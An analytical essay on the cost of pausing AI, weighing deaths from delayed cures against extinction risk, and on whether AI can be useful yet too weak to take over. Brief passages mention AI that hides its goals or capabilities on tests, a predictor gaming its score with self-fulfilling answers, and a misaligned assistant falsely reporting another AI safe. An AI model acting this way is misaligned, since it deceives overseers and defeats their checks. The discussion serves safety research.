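Suppose AI would gradually eliminate all causes of death over 20 years, and a one-year pause delayed every cure by a year. The pause would still lead to about 62 million extra deaths in total, though few would occur in the year of the pause. The total therefore depends on the share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent, and on whether the pause delays every treatment by a full year. If hospitals or clinical trials were already the bottleneck, it might delay many treatments by less.

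The popular version also leaves out the lives that a pause might save. With 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million deaths on average. Even if AI would end all death immediately, a one-year pause would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced extinction risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If AI would prevent only 1% of deaths, a reduction of about 0.008 percentage points would be enough. But a pause that didn't make AI safer would only delay AI's benefits, so supporters of a pause have to explain what researchers would achieve during it.

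One commenter wrote that pausing AI would probably do grave harm to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. That may be true if the AI could stop aging, but it is a large exaggeration if the AI only speeds up the search for new drugs, because most people alive would lose little from a year's delay.

### What a pause would cover

Any loss of life from a pause also depends on which systems it stops. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The statement allows for AI tools that improve health and prosperity. It describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, where "all humans" could again mean each person or everyone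 together.

Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop much more. As Bostrom describes their proposal, governments would agree to a treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better AI algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, although they seem to favor building superintelligence after a very long delay.

Suppose superintelligence is ten years away, and new but weaker AI systems would prevent 1% of deaths until then. A ten-year pause on superintelligence alone would cause no additional deaths during those years, because nobody could have built it yet. A pause on all new systems would lead to up to 6.2 million additional deaths. Existing models could still help with research under either policy, so these deaths would result only from the loss of further improvements. Once someone could build a superintelligence that would prevent most deaths, the narrower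 pause would also lead to a very large number of deaths.

The wider ban leaves a larger safety margin because it stops development earlier, but it gives up more medical benefits. The margin is useful because nobody knows exactly which training run would produce a superintelligence, and a system below that level might do enough AI research to reach it quickly. Someone who supports a pause should therefore state the capability level at which it begins, and someone who estimates how many lives it would lose should count only the benefits of the systems it would actually stop.

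### Objections about consent and other people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström criticizes the person-affecting standard and Bostrom's use of it. He points out that Bostrom's earlier work emphasized the enormous number of people who could live in the future. Under the person-affecting standard, those people count for nothing, even though many living people care about them. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for others, arguing that love for grandchildren, which favors a later launch, roughly balances love for grandparents, which favors an earlier one. But he considers only people who are already alive.

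Häggström also thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of extinction for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he is shocked that the paper doesn't mention consent. The surgery analogy is weakest on consent, because a surgical patient chooses to take the risk, and a failed operation doesn't kill the patient's children or anyone who refused it.

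Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised a related objection in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but said that the paper considers one component of a more complicated ethical view, and that he wouldn't argue that it is the correct one. He added that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the tradeoffs. That answers the charge that he wants a planner to decide for everyone, but it doesn't provide the consent that Häggström asks for.

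Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected more sharply. He argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If two generations in a row had each taken a 90% risk of extinction, humanity would have had only a 1% chance of surviving both. Bostrom replied that governments also do little for people who don't exist yet, and often leave them large debts. Habryka answered, correctly, that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. The person-affecting standard gives future people no weight at all, and giving them even a little changes Bostrom's results a great deal.

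Critics also worry about how others will use the paper. Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means promoting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from certain assumptions. Bostrom states in the paper that it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But as Habryka noted, he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" in the conclusion, without qualification. Bostrom admitted that people might well quote the paper in the way Kulveit feared.

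The model treats universal death as the worst outcome, but some commenters thought a badly aligned AI, or one that obeyed only a few powerful people, could cause something worse. Another objection is that the model assumes everyone gets the longer life. If only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, the world's average remaining life would rise by about four hours, and the acceptable risk would be close to zero.

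### If future generations count

If future people count, the loss from a delay of a few years is much smaller relative to what extinction would destroy. Bostrom notes that he showed in a 2003 paper that even very long delays can be best by the impersonal standard if they reduce the risk of extinction. Waiting is still risky, because something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, could end civilization first.

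Suppose that only humanity's long-term survival matters, and that dangers other than AI have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. Suppose also that launching superintelligence today has a 20% chance of doing so, and that each year of research reduces this risk by a tenth. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research lowers the risk from AI by more than the other dangers add in that year. This holds for about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI is below 1%. If superintelligence could also protect humanity from the other dangers, as Bostrom expects, a higher risk from them would favor an earlier launch.

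*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the same two kinds of danger. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. So the impersonal standard calls for more caution than the person-affecting one, but it doesn't require waiting until AI is perfectly safe.

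People can give some weight to each standard. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran Bostrom's basic model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay before launch rose from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to about 1,008. If people were willing to give up half their life expectancy, the best delay would be at least 28 years in every case in that part of the paper.

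It is uncertain whether most people would make such a sacrifice. Another commenter pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people, when asked in the plainest way, didn't consider extinction uniquely bad. But someone who expects to live for more than a thousand years gives up very little by waiting another ten, provided they survive the wait. Most of the people with a strong selfish reason to object are old or seriously ill, and many of them would die during a long pause, before they could benefit from the launch.

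### What a pause would cost at each level

Pausing economically transformative AI would lead to some deaths, because better drugs would arrive later, but far fewer than 170,000 a day. If this AI raised life expectancy by two years, even a 5% risk of killing everyone would cancel the benefit. AI at this level is very unlikely to take over by itself, so the main reason to pause would be to prevent misuse or a rapid move to stronger AI.

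Large numbers of human-level AIs could do more for medicine, mostly over decades. If they would eventually prevent 5% of deaths, delaying all of that progress by a year would lead to about 3.1 million more deaths. This is a serious argument against a careless pause, but avoiding those deaths is much too small a benefit to justify the risks that Bostrom's 97% figure appears to allow.

For moderately superhuman AI, the 60-year case may be the most useful guide. Such systems might add 20 years to people's lives, though clinical trials and aging could prevent that. It is also uncertain whether they could take over. If the starting risk were 20% and research reduced it by a tenth each year, a pause of about a decade would be better for people alive today than launching immediately.

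Bostrom's argument works as he presents it only for strongly superhuman AI, which could plausibly stop aging. If developers could make such AI safe, each year of delay could lead to tens of millions of deaths that the AI would have prevented. But a mistake is also most likely to kill everyone at this level of capability. At the actual death rate, a pause of roughly ten years can be in the interest of people alive today if the risk starts at 20% and safety research keeps making steady progress. The best pause is even longer if future generations are also given weight.

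## Whether AI can be strong enough to help and too weak to take over

A pause would lead to few additional deaths if AI below the stopping point could already deliver most of the benefits. Many people hope that society can build AI up to a certain strength, or leave certain abilities out, and get better medicine and faster science without risking takeover. This plan depends on AI becoming capable enough to provide most of these benefits before it becomes capable enough to take over.

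### The order of the two thresholds

The *benefit threshold* is the lowest level of capability at which AI can deliver a stated benefit, such as a cure for most cancers. The *danger threshold* is the lowest level at which it could cause a stated catastrophe, given the world's defenses at the time. If the benefit threshold is lower, society can keep AI's capability between the two, permanently or at least for a while. If the danger threshold is lower, any AI strong enough to help is also strong enough to cause the catastrophe. People then have to make dangerous AI safe, take the risk or go without the benefit.

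Different benefits require different levels of AI capability. Current models already help find more candidate drugs, and they are far too weak to take over. Reversing aging may require strongly superhuman AI, which would very probably win a conflict with humanity, so there may be no level at which AI could reverse aging but not take over. Anyone who promises the benefits of AI without the danger therefore has to specify which benefits they mean.

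Nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are, which makes it hard to choose a stopping point even if the benefit threshold is lower than the danger threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability runs from 0 to 100. The benefit threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60, and the danger threshold anywhere from 50 to 90.

| Level at which society stops | Chance of getting the benefit | Chance of having reached the danger threshold |
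|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 0% |
| 55 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 60 | 100% | 25% |

If the two thresholds are independent, the benefit threshold is about 94% likely to be the lower one. But there is a one-in-four chance that an AI capable enough to guarantee the benefit could also cause the catastrophe.

Several proposals try to make it more likely that AI can help without being able to take over, by building it without an ability that matters more for takeover than for medicine. If that works, the level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous rises, while the level at which it becomes useful hardly changes.

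### Specialized services and tool AI

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes AI without open-ended goals. It describes many AI services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating a book, with limited time and resources. Some of them develop new services on request, so together they could do anything people wanted from a general superintelligence. A translation service needs broad knowledge of the world, but trying to gain money or prevent its own shutdown would make it worse at translating.

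Each service could be strongly superhuman at its task, so on Drexler's account people lose very little. They give up a single system that they could tell to "make this company rich" and then leave alone, so they would have to divide that goal into tasks and make the main decisions themselves. Drexler thinks competition gives them little reason to hand over strategy, because strategic decisions are less urgent than split-second reactions in battle and leave people time to evaluate advice.

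Drexler's argument implies that dangerous agents are unnecessary, but people may build them anyway. He considers it possible, or even likely, that someone will build adaptive agents with open-ended goals such as making money. He also warns that linked services might start behaving like an agent without anyone intending it. In *Reframing Superintelligence: LLMs + 4 years*, he judged that his abstract model still fit reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. Leading companies have since concentrated on general-purpose agents, which he had hoped would offer little extra value.

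In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposes using law to prevent AI from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He calls the permitted kinds *Tool AI*. For example, AlphaGo, which plays Go, is highly capable but narrow, and a system that only answers questions can be general and intelligent but passive. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even without negligence, and caps on computing power would rule out superintelligence.

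Aguirre writes that "we may lose surprisingly little", because scientists with powerful tools could keep making discoveries. He concedes that curing all diseases would take longer, which he considers a real drawback. The AI in Amodei's medical forecast is autonomous, general and smarter than Nobel Prize winners, so Aguirre would forbid it. If laboratories and clinical trials would limit progress even with stronger AI, good tools would bring most of the gains. But if a much stronger AI could make most trials unnecessary, forbidding it would delay many cures.

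Aguirre also argues that if people wait until AGI is safe, almost everyone will still receive the rewards. This is roughly true if the wait is short. But about 62 million people die each year, so about one in 13 people now alive would die during a ten-year wait.

His line would be hard to enforce. He notes that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. Computing power is also only a rough guide to capability. His proposed cap starts at 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for the largest known training run, so it would have allowed that run, though he says regulators should adjust the figure.

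### A predictor without goals

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio leads a third proposal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and *affordances*, which are ways to act on the world. The paper's *Scientist AI* would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it could only estimate how probable an answer is. It could suggest explanations for a disease and help researchers choose experiments to test them. It could also estimate whether another AI's planned action would cause harm, so that separate software could block the action.

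People would lose the benefits of AI that works by itself, such as AI that runs a laboratory overnight or manages a company, unless they added other software to carry out the actions.

Companies train ordinary language models partly on how people react to their answers, which can favor answers that influence people. The Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed collection of data that separates "X is true" from "someone wrote X". Nothing that happened as a result of its answers would affect that training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove under stated assumptions that

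chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialized predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

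The team expects R to be small because a catastrophe would usually require many coordinated false answers about safety, which few random predictors would give. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Both reasons are plausible, but the theorem doesn't give a value for R or C. The paper also lists requirements for sorting the data but doesn't give a finished method.

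A predictor's answers can change the events they describe. If a trusted predictor announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, but if it announces that the bank is sound, the bank may survive. Either answer would turn out to be correct. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that a predictor scored on actual events could, in principle, improve its score by picking whichever of these answers scores better. Bengio and colleagues reply that they would never score their predictor on the effects of its own answers, and that separate software would choose between such answers by rules people can inspect.

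A user could still turn the predictor into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly queries it for what an agent would do next and carries out the answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 and proposed using a second Scientist AI to block harmful requests. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents built on the predictor. So the proposal raises the capability level at which AI becomes dangerous much more for accidents than for deliberate misuse.

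### Using weaker AI to make stronger AI safe

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but not capable enough, given the countermeasures, to disempower humanity. He hopes people would pass through this range on the way to stronger AI, so his plan would only postpone the benefits of stronger systems. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he argues that if AI greatly speeds up AI development while safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans, people probably won't have enough time to make the stronger systems safe.

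One commenter on *AI for AI safety* accepted a single scale of capability as a simple model, but noted that an AI's safety also depends on many other things. Two equally capable systems could be on opposite sides of the danger threshold if only one of them had bad goals or access to important computers.

Critics doubt that AI can be strong enough to help and still too weak to take over. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, which condenses an essay by Yudkowsky, argues that useful AGI would also be able to destroy the world. Even after someone builds a safe AGI, others could build unsafe ones, so the safe AGI might have to stop them, which would take enormous power. But if governments could stop them by agreement, AI would only have to help with research, which would require much less capability.

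AI can already help with some safety research, such as the TasteVal task of making a language model resist malicious prompts. That task had a clear score, but nobody has a comparable way to score whether a much stronger AI is hiding its goals. An AI assistant with bad goals might also falsely report that the stronger AI is safe.

### Whether tools can compete with agents

Even if tool AIs are safer, their users may lose to people who use agents. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents are faster because they don't have to wait for human approval. It adds that agents may also become more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data and experiments learns more from the same resources.

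He adds that an agent can always match a tool by choosing not to act. This implies that, given enough training, the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, though not necessarily much better. The size of the advantage depends on the work. A week of human review would ruin a high-speed trading program but add about 1% to the length of a two-year drug trial. Tools could therefore remain competitive in much of medicine while finance and the military switched to agents.

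*Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool AI asked for the best plan to reach a goal might recommend letting it act as an agent, because the AI is itself one of the available resources. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that training AIs to be more effective also tends to make them behave more like agents, and that companies build agents because their users want them.

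Aguirre expects this pressure too. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he imagines chief executives and military commanders deferring to AI until they do little more than click to approve its decisions. That gives him good reason to rely on legal limits, but it also means countries without them could gain an advantage.

Even a wide range would help little if self-improving AI crossed it within weeks.

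### Nielsen's argument about knowledge

The proposals to build AI without goals or autonomy assume that the main danger comes from what an AI might do. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) thinks it comes mostly from what people could do with a deep enough understanding of the world, which he calls "intrinsically dual use". Knowledge that makes viruses better at delivering gene therapy could also make a disease more dangerous. Quantum mechanics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. He sees losing control of AI as a special case of a larger problem, concentrated destructive power that is hard to defend against.

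If he is right, an honest Scientist AI could be dangerous simply because its answers are correct. He compares trying to build a stably safe AI to trying to make matches that can't start a fire. Societies reduced the danger of fire mainly by changing building materials, passing fire codes and installing alarms. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. He expects markets to provide too little protection of this kind against AI, because the harm often falls on people other than the buyers and may go unnoticed for years.

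Nielsen's argument depends on how deep the understanding has to be, which he doesn't specify. The fact that knowledge is dual use also doesn't determine whether AI becomes useful or dangerous first. As he notes, building a nuclear bomb at home is hard partly because it requires material that governments control fairly well. In software, discovering a flaw can help the owner fix it before anyone exploits it. Whether a particular discovery is dangerous depends on what else an attacker needs and how quickly defenders can respond.

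His point about speed is more persuasive. New defenses often have to wait for institutions to change, and a new drug has to go through years of trials, while an attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval. Even if AI reached the benefit threshold and the danger threshold on the same day, the harm could come years before the benefits.

### How misuse could close the range from below

Taking over the world would require AI that could overpower or replace a great many people. Someone who wants to cause a disaster may need only expert help in one subject, such as dangerous pathogens or cyberattacks. Misuse can therefore become dangerous at a much lower level of capability than takeover, and at a lower level than AI would need to cure most diseases. Aguirre recognizes this in a footnote, where he suggests stricter regulation for an expert virology system even if it is narrow and passive, although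 his general rule about three properties would treat such a system as fairly safe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to start a pandemic and each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is about 0.1%. If AI raises each person's chance to one in 10,000, the overall chance rises to almost 10%. If the company offering the AI denies that help to 99% of them, the overall chance falls to about 0.2%. The misuse threshold thus depends on who has access to the AI as well as on what it can do.

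A company can't control access to a model that anyone can download. Nielsen cites a 2023 study by a group including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, in which a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an openly available language model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic pathogen. More recently, the freely downloadable model in Epoch AI's tests broke into Firefox, and it didn't have to be better than people in general to do so.

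Attackers also face bottlenecks, since they need materials, practical skill and time, and the police may catch them before they act. Misuse would eliminate the safe range of capability only if AI removed enough of these obstacles to make a catastrophe likely before the main benefits arrived. Otherwise, society could still use AI in that range, but it would have to restrict some models and pay for better defenses.

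### Thresholds in companies' safety frameworks

Some AI companies publish their misuse thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets separate thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It rates a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could create new ones. In biology, it rates a model High if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

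Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a similar threshold for a model's ability to help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached this threshold, even though the model was still well below human-level AI.

Even with a stated threshold, it can be hard to tell when a model has crossed it, as METR's review of Anthropic's July 2026 models showed. METR suspected that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research, but it could still consider the risks low because a warning threshold is useful only if models reach it before they become dangerous. But uncertainty about whether models have crossed the warning threshold leaves less time to prepare.

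### Evidence about which threshold comes first

Researchers could test the same models for benefits and dangers. They could compare the success rate in trials of treatments a model recommends with that of treatments chosen by human teams. To measure the risk of misuse, they could give beginners harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks and see how much the model helps. If models improved at medicine while safeguards kept the help to potential attackers low, the safe range would be getting wider.

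To find out what people lose by using AI tools instead of agents, researchers could give two groups the same model, letting it act for one group and only advise the other. A small difference in drug discovery would support Aguirre's claim that society would lose little by relying on tools. If the difference grew with each new model, that would support Gwern's prediction that agents will outcompete tools.

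Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider their plans if they see signs such as AI completing weeks-long software projects by itself or automating more than half of AI research. They also recommend watching whether AI gives cyberattackers an advantage over defenders or weakens existing biosecurity safeguards. If AI automated most AI research before it made safety research much faster, Carlsmith's sweet spot would probably be too short to help.

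The level of capability at which AI could take over is the hardest threshold to locate, because nobody can safely find it by crossing it. A model that fails every test of its ability to deceive or escape may be too weak, or it may be hiding what it can do. If a model defeated deliberately weakened defenses, that would be an early warning, but repeated failure would be only modest evidence that the threshold is far away.
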